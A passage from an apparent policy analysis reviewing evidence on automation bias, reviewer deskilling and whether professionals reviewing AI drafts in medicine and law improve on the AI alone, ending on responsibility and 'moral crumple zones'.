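With the AI, average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, but the clinicians still made 290 errors in 8,000 assisted readings. In 132 of those errors (45.5%), a clinician who had been right without the AI changed to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's wrong one. Wang and colleagues attribute these errors to automation bias. They made up 1.7% of all assisted readings. In another 833 readings, clinicians who had been wrong without the AI gave the right answer with it.

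It may also overstate the AI's influence. Clinicians do not always give the same answer when they see the same scan two weeks later. In about 0.8% of readings, a clinician switched from a wrong answer to the right one even though the AI was wrong, so some of the switches from right to wrong were probably ordinary inconsistency too.

The published breakdown implies that the AI was wrong in about 9.1% of readings. The clinicians caught the mistake and reached the right answer in 67% of those readings (c), and they departed from a correct AI diagnosis in only about 0.7% of the rest (w). In the round without AI, the same clinicians got about 77% of those difficult cases right, so seeing a wrong answer lowered their accuracy by about ten percentage points.

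This is good evidence for human review, although the conditions made reviewing easier. The clinicians could examine the same scan as the software, the question was narrow, and mistakes were common enough to keep them alert. By contrast, a doctor approving a chatbot's renewal has only the answers the chatbot collected.

The study also gives a reason to doubt reviewers' own accounts of whether AI has misled them. In interviews afterwards, none of 20 clinicians from the study thought the AI had misled them, and one said its mistakes were obvious. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but a hospital cannot check whether they are aware of it by asking them.

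### Wrong suggestions and missing ones in breast screening

Radiologists did much worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. They believed a new AI product had suggested a category for each one, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

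The last column of the table, calculated with the formula, shows how often an AI would have to be wrong for each group's review to reduce the number of errors.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | AI error rate above which review helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

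These figures, including the 28% error rate, should not be taken literally, so they do not rule out human review of mammograms. Radiologists often disagree about neighbouring categories on the scale, and the formula counts any departure from a correct suggestion, however slight, as an error. Sánchez also points out that the share of wrong suggestions was far higher than in clinical systems, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The large gap between the two middle columns in every group is a more reliable finding.

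An AI system can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag something. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The size of the drop is uncertain because the sample was small and the researchers had chosen cases to include many AI errors.

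If the effect is real, it matters a lot for prescription renewals. A doctor may look less carefully when a chatbot flags no problems, as with a mammogram that has no marks on it. The renewals most likely to injure a patient are those in which the software flagged nothing, and the doctor may be worst at catching these.

### Wrong advice from a language model

The radiologists saw only a category or a mark on an image, whereas a language model gives a diagnosis in confident prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether doctors are misled when that diagnosis is wrong. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.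 Half the physicians, chosen at random, received the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six.

Graders scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with the original advice averaged 84.9%, and those with the flawed advice averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT.

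These averages probably understate the effect of each wrong answer, because half of the second group's cases contained no inserted error. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, physicians with the flawed advice were right in about 62% of the altered ones. c would then be roughly 62%, close to the figure from the knee study. But this includes some physicians who never opened the advice and so had no mistake to catch. The rate among those who read it could be lower.

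Sánchez rightly rejects the common claim that the trial shows training does not work. Every participant had taken the course, so nobody knows how untrained physicians would have done. The trial does show that doctors remain vulnerable to bad AI advice after 20 hours of training. It compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes an experiment suggesting that it is. In this simulation with 223 health professionals, incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy below what people achieved without help.

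A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used a similar design with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and 72 AI-trained physicians. All were shown serious errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

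This suggests that reviewers can do better when something shows them where to look. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because the researchers planted the errors. A second model can often spot a mistake planted in the first model's answer, but it may share the mistakes that the first model makes naturally. If all the models overlook the same drug interaction, the reviewer will see a green light despite the error.

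### Expertise and time

Expertise helps, as the mammogram experiment suggests, but even experts can be misled. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with 20 radiology residents, those with a higher level of training had roughly a tenth the odds of being swayed (odds ratio 0.09). That estimate could easily be far off because the study had so few residents and used written descriptions instead of real images. In the knee study, clinicians at every level were sometimes misled, including specialists with years of experience.

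These experiments suggest that catching mistakes depends on knowing the particular task, which complicates rules that require only a licence. A licence ensures a minimum of general competence, but a psychiatrist and a knee surgeon, both licensed physicians, would not be equally good at checking a chatbot's renewal of an antidepressant.

Time pressure almost certainly matters too, but these experiments show less about it than one might expect. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) argues that automation bias is most dangerous when reviewers are hurried, the work is demanding and the system seems authoritative, and that pathologists checking an AI's classification of bone marrow cells face all three conditions. Gitau bases this on the nature of the work and does not measure how time pressure affects error detection.

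In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case and still accepted bad advice, so extra time is evidently not enough by itself. In the knee study, clinicians outside sports medicine, who were the least able to check the software, cut their average reading time from 16.1 to 8.9 seconds when they had the AI, while the specialists' time hardly changed. The non-specialists' accuracy also improved greatly, so their quicker readings were not simply careless. Neither study randomly assigned reviewers different amounts of time, so researchers can't use these results to estimate how much worse a ten-second review is than a ten-minute one.

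### Why rare errors are harder to catch

As a model improves, its reviewer gets less practice at finding mistakes. If one renewal in 500 contains a serious error and a doctor reviews 20 a day, she will see one about every five working weeks. In between, nearly everything she sees confirms that the software is reliable. In laboratory search tasks, people generally miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

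In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when needed. Mitchell and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents and argue that people who rarely need to intervene lose awareness of what the system is doing.

The experiments probably make reviewers look more vigilant than they would be with a good system. The AI was wrong in about 9% of the knee readings, 30% of the later mammogram suggestions and half of the ChatGPT recommendations in the altered set. A physician who notices one absurd recommendation among six has a reason to check the other five.

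In the formula, c is therefore likely to fall along with e, which weakens the case for reviewing every output of a very accurate system. But w may also fall, because a reviewer who trusts the software will seldom overrule it. If she approves everything, c and w are both zero and the error rate is unchanged. The clinic then pays for review that has no direct benefit or harm, though patients and regulators may believe that someone is checking.

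### Explanations

Lawmakers often hope that an AI system's explanations will help reviewers notice its mistakes. The largest test here is the 2023 trial that Assemblymember Bonta cited, in which biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues showed 572 clinicians in 13 states nine written cases of hospital patients. MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* adds that the results use data from more than 450 of them. Some participants also saw image-based explanations, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model. JAMA's summary of the trial, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), reports that these explanations did not offset the harm from the biased models.

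Even with this kind of explanation, the clinician still has to judge whether the model relied on the right areas. Sánchez adds that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same result. A persuasive explanation, including a language model's written reasons, may increase trust without helping anyone tell good output from bad.

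However, some explanations are easier to check than others. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. If a prescription renewal comes with the patient's latest kidney result and the guideline's limit, a doctor can compare the two numbers in a few seconds. A paragraph about why the drug remains appropriate gives her much less to check. This supports the FDA's condition that software must let a professional review the basis for its recommendation, provided the basis consists of facts the professional can look up.

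Showing the model's confidence has similar limits. In the knee study, the software displayed its confidence for every scan, but in part of the range where it was uncertain, clinicians were less accurate with its help than without it. Wang and colleagues proposed withholding the AI's answer in such cases, and Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) have since studied such a strategy in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*.

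### Deciding before seeing the output

Reviewers may catch more errors if they reach their own view before they see the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system when they see its decision first. The federal law clerk who found ten fake cases in an AI memo had already finished a separate memo on the same question. Similarly, Sir Colin Birss could judge ChatGPT's paragraph because he already knew the law.

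A reviewer can also become attached to her first answer. In a trial of GPT-4 by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to the model reasoned no better than those without it. According to Sánchez, the researchers suggested, but did not test, that some physicians may have dismissed correct advice because it contradicted their first impression.

Deciding first could therefore raise both c and w. In the example where the AI was wrong 10% of the time, suppose that deciding first raised c, the share of errors caught, from 40% to 60%, and w, the share of correct drafts wrongly changed, from 2% to 5%. The error rate after review would rise from 7.8% to 8.5%. Deciding first would then be worthwhile only if the extra errors caught were more serious than the ones added. This seems likely for renewals of dangerous drugs and less likely for routine renewals.

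Physicians also defer to incorrect advice from human experts. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. A junior doctor who would accept a consultant's mistake will probably accept a chatbot's as well.

### Judges, clerks and lawyers

The older experiments on law concern risk scores like those from COMPAS. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict, with and without a score, whether defendants would miss a hearing or be arrested again. Even with the score, the participants' predictions were less accurate than the score alone, and they were poor at judging when it was right. Most of them were presumably not lawyers or judges, so the experiment is better evidence of how people in general use a score than of how courts do.

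In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied real judges in Kentucky, which had made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Judges changed how they set bail, but the number of defendants they released before trial rose only slightly, and the change faded as they returned to their old habits. This is nearly the opposite of automation bias. A judge who mostly ignores a tool will not adopt its errors or benefit from its correct predictions.

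Neither result shows how well a judge would check a model's draft order. A risk score is a probability, so even a perfect one will often appear wrong in an individual case. A draft order, however, can contain definite mistakes, and some kinds are much easier to find than others. Anyone can discover that an invented case does not exist by looking it up. A clerk has to read a ruling to catch a misstatement of it, and the judge has to open the file to notice that a draft has left out the photograph of the stained carpet.

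The medical experiments may therefore overstate how well judges would catch the AI's mistakes. A radiologist can see the image whether or not the AI has marked it, but a judge who reads only the draft depends on the model's description of the evidence. If that description omits evidence, c would be close to zero even for a very able judge.

Thousands of rulings about invented citations show that lawyers sometimes fail to check, but court records cannot supply the missing rates because nobody counts the fake cases that lawyers remove before filing. Researchers could measure these rates directly by giving clerks complete files with draft orders, planting several kinds of error in some of them, and counting both the errors the clerks find and the correct passages they change. None of the experiments above did this with lawyers, clerks or judges.

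### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Even if professionals can catch errors today, they may become worse at it after years of relying on AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark possible adenomas on the screen during the exam.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software into routine use. As Sánchez reports, they looked only at examinations that doctors performed without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The study covered 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained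 after the researchers adjusted for other recorded differences.

The study was observational, and no comparable group of doctors continued without AI over the same period. The patients examined without AI after its introduction may also have differed from those examined before. If doctors tended to use the software on patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, those examined without it would have had fewer. Adjustment can correct for such differences only if they were recorded. Because the study period was so short, seasonal changes could also have affected the result.

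Even if the fall was real, its cause is uncertain. The doctors may have lost some ability to recognize adenomas, or they may have grown used to waiting for a mark on the screen and looked less carefully when the AI was off. Lost ability could take months of practice to recover, while a doctor might correct a careless habit in a week. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, then tested everyone without it at intervals, could distinguish these explanations.

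The fall has to be weighed against the software's benefit when it is on. In a randomized trial by Repici and colleagues of 685 patients, which Sánchez also describes, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. If that gain holds in routine use, a clinic that always uses the software may find more adenomas than it did before adopting it, even if its doctors have become somewhat worse at finding them unaided. Their loss of skill would still matter when the software was unavailable or missed something, because the doctor is then the only safeguard.

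Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a task with AI may never develop the knowledge they need to supervise it. For example, a law clerk who has always started from a model's memo might not notice that ten of the cases it cites are unfamiliar. The Polish study did not test this, because all its doctors had learned to find adenomas without AI. If the warning is correct, rules that require human review are under greater threat than any of the short experiments suggest, because they depend on each new generation of reviewers being able to do the work themselves.

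### From written cases to real patients

Experiments on written or archived cases can overstate or understate how often reviewers catch the AI's mistakes in practice. A doctor responsible for a real patient may take more care than a volunteer, and she can ask another question or order a test. But she may also be tired, have 40 people waiting, and see so few AI errors that she stops expecting any. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 randomized study, notes that most earlier trials of language models used fixed written cases or structured tasks. In this study, the AI made suggestions during a spoken consultation. The study too reported a sign of overreliance, although its patients were simulated.

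Some older evidence comes from ordinary care. Computers have long produced a first reading of electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of traces in which the computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the mistake in about a quarter of cases, and about 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. So c was about 75%, somewhat higher than in the knee study and far higher than in the mammogram experiment.

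Reviewers can also work with a poor system for a long time without anyone noticing how poor it is. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. According to Sánchez, a later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could dismiss a bad one without learning how often the model was wrong.

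Wrong advice made reviewers less accurate in study after study, with images and with text, and greater expertise reduced the effect without removing it. The experiments are probably a better guide to the direction of this effect in practice than to its size. Estimates of c range from about 20% to 75%, depending on the task, the reviewer and the kind of error. A regulator cannot apply a figure from that range to prescription renewals, where the doctor sees no scan and the mistake may be a question the chatbot never asked. Utah's agreement rates do not provide a figure either, because nobody knows which of the approved renewals were wrong.

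## Do professionals with AI decide better than either alone?

A law that requires a doctor to review every prescription renewal a chatbot drafts is based on the assumption that the doctor and chatbot together make better decisions than the chatbot alone. Supporters of such laws can cite studies in which clinicians did better with AI than without it, but that comparison doesn't show whether clinicians with AI do better than AI alone.

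### Two comparisons that people confuse

Suppose doctors working alone handle 80% of renewals correctly, a chatbot handles 90%, and doctors who review the chatbot's drafts handle 86%. A clinic would gain six points by giving its doctors the chatbot, but a legislature deciding whether to require the doctors' review should be worried that the chatbot does four points better without it.

Let H, A and P be the accuracy of the human, the AI and the pair. The clinic cares about P − H, which researchers call augmentation. Synergy is P − max(H, A), which is positive only if the pair beats the better of its two members. In the example, augmentation is +6 points and synergy is −4. If the doctors were better than the chatbot and the pair did worse than the doctors alone, it would make sense to remove the chatbot.

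*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) lists three common trial designs: physicians against a model, physicians with a model against physicians without one, and a model alone against a model with physicians. Only the last design directly tests a rule that requires review.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that had measured the performance of people, AI and the two together. On average, people working with AI beat people working alone by about 0.64 standard deviations, but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by about 0.23. The losses came mainly in tasks where people chose between options, as a reviewer does when approving or rejecting a draft. The combination usually beat both people and AI alone when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the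 AI was better. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so few of them involved chatbots like today's.

Pairing professionals with AI can help on a particular task even if it hurts on average. In the knee-scan experiment by Wang and colleagues, clinicians with AI were right 96.4% of the time, compared with about 91% for the AI alone and 87% for the clinicians alone. The pairing could help because the clinicians and the AI often made different mistakes. If a doctor and a chatbot overlook the same drug interaction, pairing them will not help.

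### GPT-4 alone against physicians using it

The best-known result against pairing professionals with AI comes from a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues. Fifty physicians worked through up to six written cases, and graders scored their diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only their usual resources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

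Part of this gap probably comes from differences in how the researchers and the physicians used GPT-4. The researchers gave it each whole case with a carefully written prompt, while the physicians asked it whatever they liked and had no training in how to prompt it.

A second trial by the same group, published in 2025, had a different result. Ninety-two physicians decided how to manage patients in written cases, for example whether to start a treatment. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. Neither trial involved real patients.

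### Kenyan clinics where the AI reviews the clinician

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested AI on real patients at a much larger scale. Its tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes as she typed them. When she finished a section, such as the diagnosis, the software showed green if it found no problem and yellow if it had advice she could choose to open. Red meant a serious concern, which she had to acknowledge before continuing, but she still made every decision herself.

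*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not, over 39,849 visits. Penda chose at random who received the tool. The clinicians were clinical officers, who train for three years and do much of Kenya's primary care. A panel of 108 physicians read the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

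The panel found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with AI and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Its summary, *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), concludes that model quality "is no longer the limiting factor".

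Some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care, because the panel saw only the notes and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error, scoring 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

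A later, more rigorous study at Penda's clinics tested whether patients did better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that followed 9,347 patients of 103 clinical officers in 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial, and two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

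The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, a missed diagnosis or death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure is the decrease in adjusted odds, and the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, which could explain why the adjusted and raw results point in opposite directions.

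The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, so it could reliably detect only a very large benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. An expert panel did rate the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as better, and the odds of a higher rating were about 1.7 times those in the other group.

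Both studies compare a human using GPT-4o with a human alone, so neither shows what GPT-4o would have done by itself. A separate check in the trial provides some indirect evidence. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, and the experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716. The experts therefore considered at least 521 of the 805 decisions to depart from the advice unjustified, even if all 195 full acceptances were among the 716.

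The experts examined only cases in which the software had raised a serious objection, so this is limited evidence for letting it decide. The software was less reliable when it raised no objection. In the 2025 study, physicians found a diagnostic error in about one in five visits where its final rating for diagnosis was green. But Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that two patients died during that study, and that reviewers thought following the AI's alerts might have prevented both deaths.

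Penda's arrangement also reverses the one that most review laws are written for. At Penda, the clinician examines the patient and decides, and the software checks for mistakes, while in Utah the chatbot questions the patient and decides, and a physician does the checking. A good result in Nairobi is therefore evidence for giving clinicians an AI reviewer, but provides little evidence on whether a clinician improves a chatbot's draft.

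### Physicians who approve Google's drafts

Google has tested an arrangement much closer to what a review law would require. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) built a version of AMIE, the company's diagnostic chatbot, that questions patients but may not give them individual advice. It writes a note, a proposed diagnosis, a plan and a draft message to the patient. A physician edits these, then either approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

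The patients were actors playing 60 written scenarios by text chat. The researchers compared the AI with early-career physicians and with a mixed group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, both working under the same restriction as the AI. More experienced physicians reviewed all the drafts without knowing who had written them. After review, the leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of the AI's cases, 63.3% of the mixed group's and 53.3% of the early-career physicians'. A second AI system scored these diagnoses, but independent physicians also rated the first AI's diagnoses higher than the clinicians'.

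The researchers kept the unedited version of each draft, so they could also compare the AI alone with the AI plus a reviewer. The physicians' edits improved the AI's diagnoses in only about four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Editing produced no statistically significant improvement in the other measures of care. But reviewing took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study.

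This is the most direct evidence here against assuming that a reviewer adds accuracy, but it has serious limits. Text chat with actors is an unfamiliar way for clinicians to work, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates clinicians' performance. The reviewers could not contact the patient while reviewing. They did consistently remove details that the AI had made up, which matters even when the diagnosis stays the same. Some edits may also have served purposes that the raters did not reward, such as making a note shorter.

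Google's next study involved real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) from Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center had 100 adults chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment in Boston. A physician watched every chat live and never had to stop one. Each patient's clinician received the transcript and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before the visit.

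AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Raters who did not know the source found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of their plans. The clinicians' plans were more practical and more cost-effective.

The clinicians had AMIE's transcript, so this was closer to a comparison between AMIE and a clinician-AMIE pair than to a contest between AI and doctors, though news readers could easily take it for one. The pair also had an appointment with the patient, while AMIE had only the chat. On this reading, adding a clinician and an appointment improved the plans in two respects and made no detectable difference to the diagnoses. A study of 100 people is too small to show that two kinds of care are equally safe, and this one had no group of clinicians working without AMIE. The researchers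 also took the "final diagnosis" from the patient's chart eight weeks later, and AMIE's list may have influenced the clinicians who wrote in that chart.

### Judges and language models on the same appeal

Researchers have also compared AI with judges, though less realistically. In *Judge AI* (2025), the law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o an appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had used in an experiment with 31 US federal judges. The defendant was appealing a war crimes conviction. Spamann and Klöhn had varied how sympathetic he was and whether a precedent supported or opposed the conviction.

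The judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the sympathetic defendant's, and the precedent had no detectable effect on their decisions. But they discussed the precedent in their written reasons and did not mention what the defendant was like. GPT-4o instead followed the precedent and ignored the sympathetic details. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make it decide more like the judges, but none worked.

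*Silicon Formalism* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, used a dispute over which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 gave the legally expected answer every time, while the federal judges who had decided the same dispute gave it 52% of the time.

The defendant's likeability seems to have affected the models less than the judges, which counts in the models' favour because likeability should not decide whether a conviction stands. Following precedent more closely is less clearly an advantage, because judges have to decide how much weight a precedent deserves. The precedent in the war crimes appeal was deliberately weak, so a judge could reasonably have given it little weight. With about eight judges for each version, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

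Precedents can also be wrong. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the US Supreme Court refused to apply its own 1896 precedent to public schools and ruled that segregating them by race was unconstitutional. A model that scored perfectly for following precedent would have decided *Brown* the other way. Most cases are nothing like *Brown*, and a small-claims judge who ignored settled law would deserve criticism, but scoring every departure from precedent as an error penalizes wise departures as well as careless ones.

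None of these experiments included a judge who reviewed the model's decision. They compare H with A and leave P unmeasured.

### Law students working with AI

The best evidence on human-AI pairs in law comes from students. Jonathan Choi and Daniel Schwarcz had law students take exams with help from GPT-4 in 2023, and also graded exams that GPT-4 wrote alone. GPT-4's help raised scores on multiple-choice questions but not on essays. The weakest students gained a great deal, while the strongest did worse with it. GPT-4 alone scored like a mediocre student when given simple prompts, but with the best prompts it outscored both the average student and the average student with AI. These results resemble those of Goh's first trial, which also depended heavily on the prompt.

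Randomized studies have mostly compared students who had AI with students who did not. Choi, Schwarcz and Amy Monahan had 60 students do four legal tasks, such as drafting a contract. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved quality only slightly and inconsistently. In a 2025 trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, 127 students used either a newer reasoning model or a tool that retrieves legal sources before it answers. This time quality also improved on most tasks. The reasoning model produced deeper analysis but also more invented material, while work done with the retrieval tool had about as much invented material as work done without AI.

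These results can help a law firm decide whether to buy the software. They do not show whether a lawyer's review improves a finished draft, and results from students may not apply to experienced lawyers, since the strongest students gained least.

### What could count as a correct answer in law

Researchers can't say that a judge and a model together decide better than the model alone unless they can identify the better decision. Medicine has this problem too. According to Gitau, blood specialists can disagree about the type of the same bone marrow cell, enough to change whether a patient is diagnosed with cancer. When researchers settle such disagreements by majority vote, the model's score measures agreement with the majority and doesn't show how close the vote was. But a patient's later health can often show which doctor was right, while in a dispute over a tenant's deposit, nothing that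 happens later will show who deserved the money.

Researchers have several partial substitutes:

| Standard | How it would work in the deposit case | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Settled points | Check that cited cases exist and the arithmetic is right | Most of what the parties disagree about |
| Appeal | See whether a higher court reverses the order | Few small claims reach one, and it may leave reasonable mistakes alone |
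| Panel of judges | Ask ten judges to decide the full file independently | All ten may share a bias |
| Staged dispute | Create a file in which the researchers know who stained the carpet | How much the stain is worth |
| Irrelevant changes | Change the tenant's name and see whether the award changes | An award can be consistent and wrong |

The panel is probably the most useful standard for the amount of the award, if researchers keep the whole range of answers. If most of the ten judges would give the landlord between $700 and $1,000, an order for $900 is reasonable and one for $200 needs an explanation. Gitau describes a similar method for medical images, in which each label records how the experts were divided.

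Researchers can test whether irrelevant details change a decision without knowing the right answer. If one tenant is ordered to pay the landlord $900 and another $600, and their files differ only in the tenant's name, at least one order is wrong. Posner and Saran's comparison is most persuasive as a test of whether sympathy changed the result.

Even together, these standards don't settle how a judge should weigh fairness against the exact terms of a lease. People who believe litigants are owed a human judge would also object to a model that met all the standards.

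### From a higher score to no reviewer

Even if a model alone outscores the professional who reviews it, the case for removing the reviewer depends on several assumptions that the experiments do not test. Removing the reviewer may still be right on a narrow enough task.

One assumption is that real cases arrive as neatly organized as written ones. Whoever writes a case for an experiment has already decided which facts matter, which is often the hardest part of the work. GPT-4's high score in Goh's first trial shows that it can reason well from a good summary, but not that it would have asked the patient the questions that produced the summary. AMIE asked its own questions in Boston and did well, but the study excluded people who were pregnant, had mental health complaints or needed emergency care.

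The reviewer may also have information that the model lacks. WEMU describes a case in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. AI Consult flagged his high heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. Through a stethoscope, she heard a sound that suggested a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. She said she would have missed it without the prompt, but the software could not have heard the sound. A score based on the typed notes would not measure what she added. In a chatbot renewal, the physician may see only the chatbot's notes, so she has much less to add unless she calls the patient.

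An average score can also hide rare but disastrous mistakes. Gitau notes that the plasma cells that reveal a bone marrow cancer can be as few as 1% of the cells in a sample. Even if they make up 5%, a model that never recognizes one can still be 95% accurate. A chatbot that makes half as many mistakes as a doctor in renewing prescriptions has a better score, but it is worse if one of its mistakes injures a fetus while the doctor's lead only to extra phone calls. In the Kenyan trial, the experts judged 11 of the 1,000 red alerts clearly unsafe and inappropriate. A clinician could ignore those alerts, but a system working alone would presumably have acted on them.

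Finally, benchmarks leave out much of what professionals do. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) explains that a judge also has to manage hearings, supervise staff and handle the expectations of litigants and their lawyers. Ferrari is a federal judge in Brazil. A model that drafts better orders would not replace that work. This is a stronger reason to keep judges in courts than to make them review each routine order, since they could spend that time on their other work.

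A higher score alone is therefore not enough reason to abandon review, but these objections are not evidence that review helps. Supporters of mandatory review have a similar gap in their evidence, because a doctor can have more information than the chatbot and still make its drafts worse. Utah could test whether review helps in the second phase of the Doctronic pilot, in which the software would send renewals to the pharmacy itself and a physician would check each one afterwards. If the state instead chose half of the renewals at random for a physician to review first, outside doctors could compare the errors in the two groups without knowing which was which. The 1,000 patients in that phase would be far too few to compare injuries, but the state would learn whether the physicians were removing more errors than they added.

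## Who answers when a reviewed decision causes harm

Supporters of mandatory review argue that it makes clear who is responsible for a decision, whether or not reviewers improve it. If a doctor must approve every prescription renewal, an injured patient knows whom to hold responsible. Critics reply that the doctor may only be the most convenient person to blame for mistakes that a software company or her employer made.

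### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applied the term to people who have limited control over an automated system but take the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room didn't directly display a water level the operators needed, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters that clogged that night. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes but objects that they received most of the blame.

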